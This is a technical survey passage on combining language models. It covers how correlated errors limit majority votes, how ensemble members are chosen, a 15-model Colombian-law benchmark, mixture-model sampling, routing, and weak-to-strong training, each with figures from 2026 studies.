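Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. CAPA, their measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

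### Nine models, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how this overlap affects a vote. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 1,000 questions from each of four data sets. In two data sets, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. In a third, they chose which of two explanations fits a story, and in RewardBench, they chose the better of two responses. The last column shows a simulated vote in which the same models make their errors independently.

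| Accuracy | Best single model | Vote of nine | Vote with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Responses (RewardBench) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones under the formula for effective votes, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature hardly changed the number of effective votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

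The MNLI labels are debatable, since they record the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. If the models shared a defensible minority reading, it would count as a shared error. But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, on RewardBench, which has definite answers.

Choosing models from different developers helped little in this panel. The error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers.

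These comparisons favour the single model in one respect, because identifying the best model requires labelled examples. The nine models averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so someone without labels would gain 4.5 points on average by voting instead of choosing a model at random. Once the panel was fixed, using labels to weight the votes by accuracy only raised its MNLI score from 72.0% to 72.2%.

### Choosing the members

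Labelled examples can also be used to choose the models in an ensemble. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that for yes-or-no questions, if the models' errors are independent and each model beats chance, the best ensemble of k models consists of the k most accurate. When errors are correlated, a weaker model that fails on different questions can improve the ensemble more than a stronger one that repeats the mistakes of the models already chosen.

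Their account of correlated errors is a model of shared difficulty. Each question has a hidden level of ease, U, which is the same for every language model, and each model j adds some private luck, ξⱼ. Both are standard normal variables, and they combine into a score:

Zⱼ = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξⱼ

The model answers wrongly if its score is below a threshold, which is set to match its error rate ε. If ρ is 0, only private luck matters and the errors are independent. If ρ is 1, all models with the same error rate fail on exactly the same questions. (For values in between, the correlation between the errors themselves is lower than ρ.)

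With very many equally accurate models, private luck cancels out in the vote and U decides the result. The majority is wrong whenever √ρ · U is below the threshold Φ⁻¹(ε), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the error can't fall below

Φ( Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ )

If each model is right 80% of the time, this floor is 3% when ρ is 0.2, 13% when it is 0.55 and 19% when it is 0.9. No other way of combining the answers can get below it under these assumptions.

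Turkmen and colleagues tested 12 language models on 8,366 yes-or-no statements made from medical exam questions. The average ρ was 0.55. The fitted model also reproduced how often many of the language models failed together, which is a stricter check than matching how often pairs did.

Their selection method starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the one whose answers provide the most new information about the correct answer, given the models already chosen. It picked GPT-5-chat (83.1% accurate), GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (72.9%), and passed over two more OpenAI models. These five had an error of 16.3%, against 17.0% for the five most accurate models and about 16.9% for GPT-5-chat alone. The ensemble therefore reduced GPT-5-chat's error by about 0.6 percentage points, but required five times as many model calls and some 6,700 labelled statements.

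On general-knowledge questions, combining the best six of 13 models gave an error of 14.1%, compared with about 15.0% for the best single model. Combining all 13 raised the error to 17.1%. The combining rule looks up which answer was usually right for each pattern of votes, and 13 models can produce 8,192 patterns, more than the 8,000 labelled statements available to fit it. Choosing models mainly because they differed also worked badly. On the medical questions, a selection rule that penalised similar predictions picked a model with 66% accuracy second, and the ensemble's error levelled off at around 17.3%.

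### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A benchmark from October 2026 shows how large the gap can be between what a group of models "knows" and what a vote can extract. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 0.746 |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 0.843 |
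| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.905 |
| At least one of the 15 is right | 0.984 |

The vote scored well above the average member but got about 19 fewer questions right than the best one. On average, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

The figure of 0.984 overstates what combining the models could achieve. Reaching it would require always knowing which model to trust, which in effect means already knowing the answers. The figure also rises with the number of models, however bad they are. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of questions.

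Manrique and colleagues conclude that no unsupervised way of combining the answers can recover this knowledge. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they report only a plain vote. In that vote the weakest model, which scored 0.577, counts as much as the strongest. A vote among the four best models, which all scored above 0.85, might have done better.

### Sampling from an average of models

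A vote combines finished answers. Developers can also average the models' probabilities for the next token and sample from the average. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, point out that nobody needs to run every model to do this. Suppose that model i has weight λᵢ and gives token y the probability Mᵢ(y). The average gives y the probability

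P(y) = Σᵢ λᵢ Mᵢ(y)

Sampling a token from the weighted average of the models' distributions is equivalent to picking one model at random, with probability λᵢ for model i, and sampling a token from it alone. Either way, the chance of getting y is Σᵢ λᵢ Mᵢ(y).

The three networks that gave "fox" probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.45 average 0.60. Sampling from that average gives "fox" 60% of the time, as often as picking one of the networks at random and sampling from it. The average's accuracy on a single sampled answer is therefore the weighted mean of the members' accuracies, which can't exceed that of the best member. Any gain has to come from the decision rule, such as always taking the most probable answer (here, "fox") or voting over many samples. Taking the most probable answer from the average requires running all the models, and Fu and colleagues note that their shortcut fails in that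 case.

The argument applies to answers drawn in one step. When a new model is picked at every token, the models can complement each other within a single answer. Suppose a problem has two steps. Model A gets the first right with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and model B does the reverse. Each model alone solves the problem 9% of the time, but picking one at random for each step gives a 0.5 chance at each and solves it 25% of the time. If instead A has a 0.9 chance at both steps and B has a 0.1 chance at both, switching between steps still gives 25%, while picking one model at random for the whole problem gives 41%.

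In the experiments, picking one model per token was about as accurate as computing the full average and 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast. On the GSM8K maths problems, a general model scored 79.8%, a smaller maths model scored 79.4%, and the two together scored 83.0%. On three other benchmarks, the pair scored within about a point of the better model. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because Fu and colleagues searched for the best weights and reported the results for those. They also restricted the choice to the top five or ten tokens at each step, which itself changes the decision rule. All the models have to stay in memory, even though only one runs at a time.

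### Where combining has paid off

Other direct tests against a strong single model have found small gains or none. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-model juries scored 89.61% and used three times the compute of the best single judge, which scored 89.55%.

Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, combined fine-tuned GPT-4o with two other language models and, separately, with two older kinds of correction system. Neither combination was significantly better than GPT-4o alone. An earlier ensemble of seven weaker systems had raised the main score from 0.586 for its best member to 0.629, but GPT-4o by itself scored 0.660. Labib and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the models making similar errors, since two of them had nearly the same ranking of error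 types by how well they corrected them (a correlation of 0.947). Similar strengths by error type are weaker evidence of shared mistakes than failures on the same sentences would be.

Voting by family, which gives each developer one vote, can help when one developer's models dominate the ensemble. Suppose an ensemble has five models from one developer and one each from two others. If the five share a mistake, they win a plain vote, but the other two can outvote them when each developer has one vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, shows that this works when errors are more correlated within families than between them and each family is usually right. The benefit disappears when the families are equally large. It should also be small for panels like Kohli's, where models from different developers were nearly as alike as models from the same one.

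Nearly all these tests use short lists of possible answers. Wrong answers can vary more on open-ended problems, and *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) argues that voting can then succeed even when the models' errors are substantially correlated.

Agreement between models, like agreement between samples from one model, helps to decide which answers to check. On MNLI, Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 questions and right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% of the rest. Unanimous models are still wrong far more often than they would be if their errors were independent, so the number of votes required to accept an answer has to allow for correlated errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a shared-difficulty model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. It used the fitted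 model to choose the number of votes required when wrongly accepting an answer is worse than wrongly rejecting one, or the reverse.

Another option is to let a model choose among the candidate answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for examining the reasoning behind each answer instead of counting answers. But the judging model can share the candidates' errors. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to the small Qwen model's 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Running code, as in Ma and Zhang's experiment, checks answers without relying on another model's opinion.

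Routing sends each question, or each token, to one model, so an answer takes about as much compute as a single model plus the router. Fu and colleagues describe random selection as the simplest router. They expect trained routers to gain more because they can use the input to choose a model, but they did not test one. A router needs labelled examples for training and can help only if something in the question indicates which model will get it right.

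Models can also be combined during training. Goel and colleagues tested this on 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. In each pair, a small model fine-tuned for the task labelled the examples, and a larger model trained on those labels. Before this training, the larger models averaged 75.1% accuracy and the small ones 79.2%. Afterwards, the larger models averaged 82.5%, and they still needed only one run per answer. They gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes had differed more. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. To show that the difference in mistakes caused the gain, researchers would need a way to make one model less similar to the other without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.
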